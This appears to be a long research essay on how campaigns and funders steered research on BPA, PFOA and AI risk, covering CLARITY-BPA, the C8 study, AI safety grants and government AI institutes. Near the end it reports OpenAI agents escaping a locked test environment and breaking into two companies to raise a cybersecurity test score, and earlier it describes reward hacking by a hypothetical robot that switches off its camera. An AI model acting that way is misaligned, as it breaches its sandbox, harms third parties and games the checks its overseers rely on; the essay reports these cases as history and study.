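NIEHS launched a targeted BPA programme in 2009. Birnbaum, then the institute's director, and her colleagues credit a 2007 statement by scientists and a 2008 government report with prompting it, and mention no campaign. Agencies seldom credit campaigners, so this omission is weak evidence that campaigners had no influence. Scientists and campaigners also overlapped. Pete Myers, for example, was a scientist who founded Environmental Health News and co-wrote *Our Stolen Future*.

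The new programme began with $14 million from the government's economic stimulus package, which paid for ten two-year studies. Spivey (2009), in *NIEHS Funds Human BPA Research*, put the institute's total spending on BPA at about $30 million over two years. Congress had not set aside this new stimulus money for BPA, so the institute could have spent it on other hazards. The money also drew in scientists who had been working on other subjects. Kim Harley, an epidemiologist at Berkeley, had been following 300 children and had stored their urine samples. "We haven't focused on BPA before," she told Spivey, but the grant let her start.

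### CLARITY-BPA

The 800 studies had not settled whether BPA was safe. Regulators rely mainly on guideline studies, which follow internationally agreed procedures and measure a standard list of outcomes such as organ weights and tumours. University scientists usually run smaller experiments with newer techniques. *Advancing human health risk assessment* (2019) describes a dispute in which a few guideline studies supported BPA's safety while hundreds of small academic studies pointed to harm.

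NIEHS, the FDA and the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing programme, tried to resolve the dispute over BPA's safety by running regulatory and academic studies on rats from the same colony. The project, CLARITY-BPA, began in 2012 at an FDA laboratory in Arkansas. Staff dosed pregnant Sprague-Dawley rats from the sixth day of pregnancy and their pups from the day after birth. Some pups received doses only until weaning, at three weeks, to show whether early exposure did lasting harm. Others received them for up to two years. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes the 14 groups in the main, or "core", study.

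| Treatment | Daily dose (micrograms per kg of body weight) | Dosed until weaning | Dosed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing liquid only | 0 | 1 group | 1 group |
| BPA | 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 | 5 groups | 5 groups |
| Ethinyl estradiol | 0.05 or 0.5 | None | 2 groups |

The study included ethinyl estradiol, the synthetic estrogen in contraceptive pills, to test whether the rats could respond to an estrogen. The FDA estimated that people take in less than 1 microgram of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day from food, so even the lowest BPA dose was above normal human intake.

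Fourteen university researchers received animals or tissue from the same facility, each to study a different organ or function, such as the heart, the ovary or behaviour. They did not know which dose the animals had received, according to the National Toxicology Program's *CLARITY-BPA Program*. NIEHS offered about $2 million in its call for proposals, *Research Consortium for 2-Year Bisphenol A Toxicity Study (U01)*, and did not require applicants to have experience with BPA.

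Michigan State University (2026) puts the cost of the whole project at roughly $30 million, whereas Myers told Environmental Health News that it was about $15 million. The higher figure matches what Spivey reported in 2009 for all the institute's BPA research, so somebody may have confused the two costs.

### One project, two conclusions

The FDA released a draft of the core study in February 2018 and described the effects as minimal. The draft reported more mammary tumours at one of the five doses, in one of the two sets of rats, according to Healio (2018). Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists concerned about FDA's conclusions on BPA safety* (2018) noted that the agency repeated that BPA was safe in its authorised uses before independent reviewers had examined the draft. Many of the university researchers, by contrast, reported effects at very low doses.

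Much of the disagreement concerns effects that appear at a low dose but not at higher ones. Toxicologists usually expect a larger dose to do more harm, so they suspect these effects are due to chance. Even if BPA did nothing, comparing ten BPA groups with controls on a single measurement would produce at least one "significant" difference about 40 per cent of the time, unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. But hormones can have effects at low doses that fade or reverse at higher ones. Birnbaum and colleagues describe U-shaped results, in which low and high doses have more effects than doses in between. On that view, the isolated tumour increase is a warning. Séralini's team had explained its own results similarly.

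The university researchers also thought the design had made real effects hard to find. Jerry Heindel, who ran the grants at NIEHS, said that extra estrogen does not bring puberty forward in this strain of rat, as it does in others. Thomas Zoeller of the University of Massachusetts gave some of the rats a drug that suppresses the thyroid and found their brains almost unaffected, which he called unprecedented. But *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* points out that ethinyl estradiol clearly affected the rats' estrogen-sensitive organs. The strain therefore responds to a strong estrogen, though perhaps not to a weak one.

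Contamination was another worry, because in a 90-day preliminary study the untreated rats had as much BPA in them as the rats on the four lowest doses. For the main study, staff checked the feed, water, bedding and cages for BPA, but Zoeller objected that nobody had measured it in the untreated rats.

Some university researchers also received too few animals. Gail Prins, who studies the prostate, had calculated that she needed 18 per group, but one of her groups had only four. She suspected the FDA of doing this on purpose. John Bucher, one of the project's leaders, said that the organisers had "probably overpromised". Groups this small, like Séralini's groups of ten, weaken the positive findings as well as the reassuring ones.

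In October 2021 the organisers published a compendium of both sets of results. NIEHS (2021) said when announcing it that current regulatory studies may miss some health hazards. Daniel Doerge, an FDA toxicologist, had already told a conference in Italy that the two sides were separated by "a chasm that is not going to be breached", according to Environmental Health News' *A scientific stalemate leaves our hormones and health at risk*. The project did narrow the dispute to the choice of measurements and how to interpret them, since nobody could now blame the disagreement on different laboratories or different batches of rats.

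### Europe's limit

The European Commission instructed EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, to take CLARITY-BPA into account when reassessing BPA, according to EFSA's 2023 opinion, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*. EFSA cut the tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. The lowest BPA dose in CLARITY-BPA, the most expensive study of the chemical, was 12,500 times the new limit, so the study provided no direct evidence about exposures near that limit.

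EFSA relied mainly on an increase in Th17 immune cells in mice. The European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs, objected that BPA had not affected these cells in CLARITY-BPA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, which sides with EFSA, replies that nobody in the project measured them. It adds that the lowest dose affected several organs, including the brain, prostate and ovary.

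The EU later banned BPA in most materials that touch food. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025; a NOAEL is the highest dose at which a study finds no harm) reports that regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still consider current exposure safe. They estimate that people take in less than 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day from food. An intake at the top of that range would be 2,500 times the European limit.

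### "BPA-free"

A campaign against a named chemical gives a company a reason to stop using that chemical, but not to find a safer one. Many makers of plastics and receipt paper replaced BPA with similar chemicals such as bisphenol S, and could then sell their products as "BPA-free". When companies adopted bisphenol S, it had been the subject of far fewer studies than BPA's 800. Regulators who assess chemicals one at a time generally treat a substitute as a new case, even if its molecule is nearly the same. The chlorine campaigners had hoped to avoid this by restricting a whole class of chemicals at once.

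The substitute may be no worse, but a shopper who avoids BPA may be swapping a disputed risk for one that hasn't been measured. Hunt has since lost a second experiment to similar contamination and now considers the replacements equally troublesome. She would like to "vote the bisphenols off the planet", but her more immediate aim is to change how regulators test such chemicals.

### The C8 settlement

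The best-known study of PFAS in people began with a dispute over cattle. In 1984 a family near Parkersburg, West Virginia, sold farmland to the chemical company DuPont, which used it as a dump for waste from its nearby factory. The family blamed the dump for illness and the deaths of almost 300 cattle, and settled with DuPont in 2001. Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues (2009) report in *The C8 Health Project* that local drinking water contained PFOA, a PFAS also called C8 after its eight carbon atoms, and that thirteen residents then sued on behalf of everyone affected.

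DuPont settled in November 2004 for $107 million. The agreement set aside $70 million for the people affected, and the two sides later decided to distribute it through a health survey. Anyone who could prove a year's exposure to the contaminated water received $150 for answering questions and another $250 for giving blood. In 13 months, 69,030 people took part, about four-fifths of the residents of the six water districts. Their blood averaged 32.9 nanograms of PFOA per millilitre, compared with about 5 for Americans generally.

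The settlement also created the C8 Science Panel of three epidemiologists, who had to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to any disease, which the agreement defined as a link that was more likely than not. They conducted 11 studies over five years, and their team interviewed 32,712 adults again, according to *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*. By 2012 they had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol.

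Unlike on Long Island, a null result here had legal consequences. The West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* reported that members of the lawsuit could not claim for any disease the panel had not linked to PFOA. That gave participants a reason to overstate their illnesses, so the survey checked 18 reported diagnoses against medical records.

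The lawsuit caused this research more clearly than any campaign caused the BPA programme. No public funder had planned to test the blood of 69,000 people, and Frisbee and colleagues knew of no larger study of a community exposed to these chemicals. Researchers were still using the data in 2022, when *Perfluoroalkyl Substance Serum Concentrations and Cholesterol Absorption-Inhibiting Medication Ezetimibe* examined records from 44,126 adults.

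Regulation had begun before the panel finished. The EU banned PFOS, a related compound, in 2008, and EPA had a programme to remove PFOA from emissions and products by 2015. Since then, American and European regulators have set limits on some PFAS in drinking water, and in 2020 the European Commission proposed measures against PFAS as a group. The C8 findings were part of a growing body of evidence, so it is hard to say how much of the later regulation they caused.

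### Which chemicals get the papers

BPA and PFOA could be exceptions. Two groups of researchers have counted how scientific papers are spread among chemicals across the whole field: Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, and Kristiansson, Coria and colleagues (2021), in *Does the scientific knowledge reflect the chemical diversity of environmental pollution?*.

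| | 2011 count | 2021 count |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2000–2009 | 2000–2019 |
| Journals | 78, in environmental science, toxicology and public health | 15, in ecotoxicology |
| Papers | 119,636 | 131,227 |
| How a chemical counted | A database had linked the paper to the chemical's registry number | Its name or number appeared in the title, abstract, keywords or chemical list |
| Most-studied chemicals | 20 had 12% of all links, 100 had 24% | 11 had 25% of all mentions, 65 had 50% |

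The later figures look more extreme partly because the first count's total included natural substances such as hydrogen, while the second searched only for 18,928 chemicals that people make or use. The papers it searched did not mention 81 per cent of them. Some of those missing chemicals will have appeared in medical journals or in companies' unpublished tests, so the share that nobody has studied is smaller. A mention may also be only one measurement among many.

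Neither BPA nor any PFAS was among the top twenty in the 2011 count, and the top ten were all metals or similar elements, led by copper and lead. Grandjean and colleagues attribute this to habit and convenience, because a cheap, common instrument measures metals, supervisors pass on the methods they know, and reviewers favour subjects in which they are expert. The researchers call the result a Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more.

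An official priority list did little to change this. In 2006 EPA named thirteen widely produced chemicals as urgently needing study. Papers in the 78 journals referred to them 36 times a year before the list and 39 times a year afterwards, and never mentioned five of them. One exception was triclocarban, an antibacterial ingredient of soap, which went from eight links in seven years to 35 in the next four.

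Kristiansson and colleagues found that law and money had more influence. The share of papers on lindane, an insecticide, fell from 1.5 per cent in 2000 to 0.05 per cent in 2019, after an international ban. Research on medicines in the environment grew as funders directed money to it. Companies concentrated on chemicals in which they probably had a commercial interest. They were involved in 58 per cent of the papers on D5, a cosmetics additive that European regulators were scrutinising.

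Neither group tested the effect of campaigns, which would require comparing similar chemicals with and without them. Campaigns cannot explain much of the overall pattern, since scientists were studying copper and lead intensively long before any modern campaign. But campaigners may be better than officials at getting a neglected chemical studied intensively. The thirteen chemicals EPA labelled received little public attention, whereas BPA became the subject of a public controversy and then got its own funded programme.

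### The case for depth

Citizens Against Government Waste's *More Clarity that BPA is Safe* argued that the money for CLARITY-BPA would be better spent on any other useful research. If the study cost $30 million, the same money would have bought basic tests on about 120 chemicals, at Denison's figure of $250,000 for each set.

Those tests would have revealed obvious poisons, but probably not the subtle hormonal effects at issue with BPA. They would also have produced so little data on each chemical that regulators could have interpreted it either way. The in-depth C8 study, by contrast, gave doctors, courts and regulators a list of diseases to work with. And the detailed study of PFOA and PFOS gave scientists and regulators reason to examine thousands of related chemicals.

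Work on one chemical can also improve the study of others. NIEHS brought more than 40 BPA researchers together to agree on doses and methods and to share tissue, then set up similar groups for engineered nanomaterials and the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. The field has also broadened despite the attention to a few chemicals. The number of chemicals that ecotoxicologists mentioned in a year rose from 515 in 2000 to 1,716 in 2019, mostly because they published more papers.

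## AI, 2015 to 2022: two sets of campaigners and funders

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) grew in two communities. One began with products already in use, much as campaigners against BPA and PFAS had begun with chemicals already in people's bodies. Its members studied software that advised judges on defendants or guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The other community worried about machines far more capable than any that existed in 2015. Their scenario was as speculative as Drexler's, but they had rich patrons, which molecular manufacturing had lacked. Scientists did much of the campaigning in both communities.

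### The open letter

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue a badly chosen goal so effectively that it wiped them out. In one simplified example, a factory system meant to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the annual budget of Bostrom's institute at about $1 million and gives a similar figure for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that approached the problem through mathematics and logic.

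In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January, including all three founders of Google's DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

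Four days later, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. He said he agreed with the leading researchers who thought AI safety was important (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk had signed the letter and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, so he probably needed little persuading, but the signatures gave him a respectable reason to donate.

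The signatories had not endorsed Bostrom's scenario. The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and its main demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Open Philanthropy could not tell how many signatories thought the risk of losing control of an advanced machine deserved research.

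Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, asking for about $100 million. The institute chose 37 in July 2015 and planned to give them about $7 million. Some worked on how machines could learn what people want by watching their behaviour, and one MIRI researcher studied superintelligent systems directly. Others studied the effect of AI on the economy or ways for AI systems to explain their decisions. The largest award described in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* was $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

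A campaign led to this research, though researchers had run much of the campaign. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), its staff tried to judge how much of the work would have happened anyway. They thought eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, and that these people were fairly likely to have done similar work without the grants. Nine other projects looked promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they had not examined the projects in depth. They had also become more worried that applicants were presenting their existing work as safety research. American agencies had similarly counted unrelated projects as nanotechnology safety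 research.

The letter was also part of the reason an official at the National Science Foundation, a public agency that funds much American university research, contacted Russell. Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

### Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna funded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its staff had been discussing AI with MIRI since 2011, when they worked for GiveWell. They paused their own inquiry when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, attended it, and named AI risk a priority two months later. The conference probably sped up a decision they were already approaching.

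In 2016 Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why AI would become a major priority. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years someone would develop AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe. He ranked job losses and inequality lower because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected. He did not think the AI systems of the time posed catastrophic risks.

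| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 projects chosen by the Future of Life Institute | About $7 million over up to 3 years |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over 5 years |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over 3 years |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over 3 years |

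Russell led the Berkeley centre, and Open Philanthropy (2016) understood that he would not have announced it without substantial new funding. The foundation later gave a further $12 million. Its grant to MIRI, described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was $1.25 million a year, about as much as MIRI's entire revenue in 2014.

Nearly two-thirds of the money in the table went to OpenAI, then a non-profit company that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Adding up the table would therefore greatly overstate spending on safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it mainly wanted influence over a company that might become extremely important, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same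 house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These close ties make it hard to tell whether the funders persuaded the scientists or the scientists persuaded the funders.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) set out a research agenda on accidents, meaning harm that results from a system's poor design rather than anyone's intention. MIRI had announced a technical agenda eighteen months earlier, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), and another, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), accompanied the open letter, although people sometimes call the 2016 agenda the field's first. The 2016 agenda was new in proposing experiments on modern machine learning, in which software learns from data or from trial and error.

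"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It needs to behave well even when people can check its work only occasionally (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). And habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

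Amodei and colleagues argued that discussing accidents did not require superintelligence and that extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. A scientist who found Bostrom's book absurd could still test reward hacking on an ordinary computer. Drexler's supporters had never had experiments this easy to run to offer sceptics. The research agenda was also directly linked to the campaign, because a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano, one of its six authors.

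*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, but treated them as separate problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the earlier paper's five problems with real cases to look for aspects of the harm that such frameworks neglect.

### COMPAS

In May 2016, a month before that agenda appeared, the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Attorney General Eric Holder had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study possible bias in such scores, but the commission was not doing so. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives this as ProPublica's reason for doing its own study. The reporters got the scores from the sheriff of Broward County under Florida's open-records law, so they did not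 need cooperation from Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS.

They compared the scores with what happened over the following two years, counting an arrest for a new crime as reoffending. The error rates below come from 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
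| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica and its critics, including Northpointe, had the arithmetic right but emphasised different rows. ProPublica emphasised the last two, which show that the score's mistakes tended to harm black defendants and favour white ones. The critics emphasised the second, which shows that a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

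Mathematicians and computer scientists soon showed that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both ways if one group reoffends more often. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in group A reoffend and 30 of every 100 in group B. In both groups, the score rates 60 per cent of reoffenders as high-risk, and 60 per cent of the people it rates as high-risk reoffend. In group A it rates 50 people as high-risk and is wrong about 20, or 40 per cent of the 50 who do not reoffend. In group B it rates 30 people as high-risk and is wrong about 12, or 17 per cent of the 70 who do not reoffend. If those two error rates were made equal, a high-risk rating would be correct more often in one group than in the other.

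The choice between the two kinds of fairness therefore depends on which mistakes matter more, and more data can't settle that. The technical research led back to a political question, whereas regulators had narrowed the dispute over milk hormones to health. The difference in reoffending is also open to question, because heavier policing of one group would produce more arrests. ProPublica had tested the software but not how well judges did without it, and Alexandra Chouldechova noted in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that such tools are generally more accurate than professional judgement.

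ProPublica is a newsroom, not a campaign group, but its story had the effect campaigners hope for. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) credits it with a "spike of interest" in fair prediction, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a critical re-examination, agrees that the story helped to propel the research. The subject was not new. Amodei and colleagues could already cite six works on fairness in June 2016, and a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme had found similar racial differences in the errors of another score. As with *Toxic Ignorance*, publicity drew much more attention to a problem that was already known.

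### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one collection of photographs that researchers used for such tests and 86.2 per cent of another. A program could therefore do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good overall result.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) assembled a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. The photographs were official portraits, with steady lighting and people facing the camera, so poor pictures cannot easily explain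 the errors. The test did not cover face recognition, which police use to identify suspects, but the paper cited earlier evidence that it too was less accurate for women and black people.

Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, before the paper came out. She could produce evidence for her own campaign, whereas opponents of GM crops had mostly relied on other people's experiments, such as Losey's.

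### A conference, an institute and a company's money

*Gender Shades* appeared in 2018 at the first meeting of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency now called FAccT. By then researchers had been working on algorithmic fairness for roughly a decade. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the field's growth from a slow start to prominence. The conference mostly published machine-learning papers on fairness, but *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that the share of work on law, ethics and social science grew between 2018 and 2021.

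The AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017 and from the start studied bias as well as AI's effects on work and civil rights. Its founders, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google, were also researchers who became campaigners, and the institute published recommendations for governments and companies.

Public money followed in 2019, when the National Science Foundation and Amazon announced a programme on fairness in AI, with each contributing up to $10 million over three years. The foundation chose the projects, but Amazon, which sold AI systems, helped pay for research on their possible flaws. The combined maximum of $20 million is less than half the total in the earlier table, but the two figures are a poor guide to the balance between safety and fairness research, because most of the OpenAI grant did not pay for safety work and universities were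 already supporting fairness research through salaries and ordinary grants.

### Killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012, fits neither community. It wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Such weapons could kill people long before anyone builds a superintelligence, but the coalition was trying to prevent a harm rather than measure an existing one, as ProPublica had. It mainly asked governments for a ban and did not need research to make its case.

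The coalition nevertheless gained some research from the other community's funders. The Future of Life Institute awarded $136,000, about 2 per cent of its 2015 grants, to Heather Roff's project on human control of AI weapons. That summer the institute also published its own letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 20,000 people signed. The coalition was already campaigning when Roff received the grant, so it may have helped the subject attract funding, but the money came from donors whose main concern was advanced AI.

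### Early attempts at a bridge

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the division into two camps was a mistake. Work on making today's systems understandable and accountable could help with more powerful ones, and the rules that governments adopt early may shape their later options. They wanted researchers in each camp to pay more attention to these connections.

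*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, argued that people were using "near-term" and "long-term" to cover four separate matters: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects occur, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. Neither label would describe well a study of what a system already in use might do to democracy over several decades. If researchers stated their priorities on each of the four, two people in opposite camps might find that they disagreed about only one.

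## AI, 2023 to 2026: campaigns, budgets and public testing

A few rich donors provided most of the early money for research on the dangers of AI. In 2023 the British government set up a public body to test the most advanced models, and campaigners can claim some of the credit. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so politicians would have been thinking about AI in 2023 even without the campaigns.

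### From the pause letter to Bletchley

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, published another calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. The signatories also wanted liability rules, new regulators and more public funding for AI safety research, according to Fortune (2023). AI companies did not pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute counted more than 30,000 signatures and credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk.

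The British government put £100 million into an AI taskforce in April, a month after the letter, but it had announced the taskforce on 13 March, nine days before the letter came out. The funding announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, focused mainly on economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" British capability. It also promised safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to use it.

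By the autumn ministers were describing the same £100 million as funding for AI safety. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of experts signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies. In June the UK government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce and linked the job to a coming summit on AI safety. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called the £100 million "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". He also quoted the extinction statement and announced the AI Safety Institute.

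This is the best-documented link between an AI campaign and a research decision. The link is to the purpose of the money, which was already available. Sunak may also have been looking for support for something he had already decided to do. He argued from the statement that "so many of the biggest developers" were themselves giving the warning, so the company heads' signatures may have counted for more than the academics'. His other reasons included an assessment by the intelligence services, which he had just published, and his argument that only governments could properly judge risks to national security.

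The research that followed was largely new. Sunak said that until then only the companies developing AI had been testing its safety. By 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT (2026). Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It studies whether AI can help with cyber-attacks, whether models behave as intended, how people could control those that don't, and how AI might influence people's views. It has also set aside more than £15 million for outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects.

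In November 2023, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park for a summit whose objectives included joint research on evaluating models. Sunak had proposed an international panel of experts, like the one for climate change, to report on the state of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the resulting International AI Safety Report. British ministers soon cited its 2025 edition as a reason to study risks that come from the models themselves.

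### Two institutes change their names

Sunak had promised that the AI Safety Institute would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

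Campaigners objected, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was deeply concerned (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). UKAuthority reported the complaint that the government was abandoning harms it had promised to tackle through its AI institute, and that the public wanted more assurance about AI, not less.

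Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament ten days later that the new name reflected what the team had always worked on. He said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, but gave no budget for either. Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, also said that the focus had been on security from the start. They may be right about the research. Neither the announcement nor Kyle's statement names a project that had to stop, so campaigners may have lost mainly a promise. But Sunak had made that promise in public, and it is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim that the team's work had always matched the new name.

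The new remit covered present AI harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse as well as catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. A new team working with the Home Office would look for ways to stop people using AI to make abuse images. Ministers kept the harms caused by criminals or hostile states. A recruitment program that marks down women's applications has no attacker, so it fell outside the security institute's remit, much as farm closures had fallen outside the American review of the milk hormone.

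American officials went further. President Biden's government had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In February 2025 President Trump's administration was preparing to dismiss many of the institute's staff, who were mostly recent recruits and therefore easy to fire, according to Axios (2025). Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris, to which the Americans had not invited the institute's staff, that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Fortune (2025) connected the planned cuts with the British renaming a few days after the summit, and noted that both countries had refused to sign the summit's declaration.

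In March NIST told the outside scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) listed its new concerns as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with the capabilities and hidden weaknesses of foreign AI. The American agenda thus kept weapons but dropped fairness and the fear that people might lose control of AI, which Lutnick did not mention. In 2026 NIST also renamed the group of outside scientists and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*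 treats this as part of the same shift.

Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate therefore lost ground in Washington, for a reason that had little to do with either side. Axios attributed the administration's thinking to innovation, national security and competition. A deleted phrase is weak evidence of a cancelled experiment, since a scientist can measure the same thing under another name, but anyone applying to work with the institute could see which words to avoid.

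### Statements and break-ins

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a third appeal, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and thought no letter on AI safety had drawn a broader group.

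A scientific consensus would take a great deal of research, but the signatories did not ask anyone to fund it. The statement gave policy researchers a reason to work out how such a ban might work. Its influence on government budgets is harder to find. When ministers announced new British funding a year later, they spoke of cyber-attacks, disease and dependence on foreign technology.

The next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July 2026 and asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Fortune (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison later recorded 1,324 signatories. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work, in a response reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*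 by the commentator thezvi. The letter was a request for research, since governments cannot enforce a slowdown without some way of telling who is training what. It was not a civil-society campaign in the usual sense, because the signatories worked for the businesses they wanted the government to be able to slow down.

A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training and said soon afterwards that the pace of development might have to be managed. A letter with more than a thousand signatures probably takes longer than a week to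 organise, so news of the break-ins is unlikely to have prompted it. But the news may well explain why so many senior people signed and why the letter got attention.

The break-in is also a better explanation than any letter for what governments did next. In October Britain announced a package that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at about £600 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put pressure on governments. The way ministers divided the money points in the same direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items:

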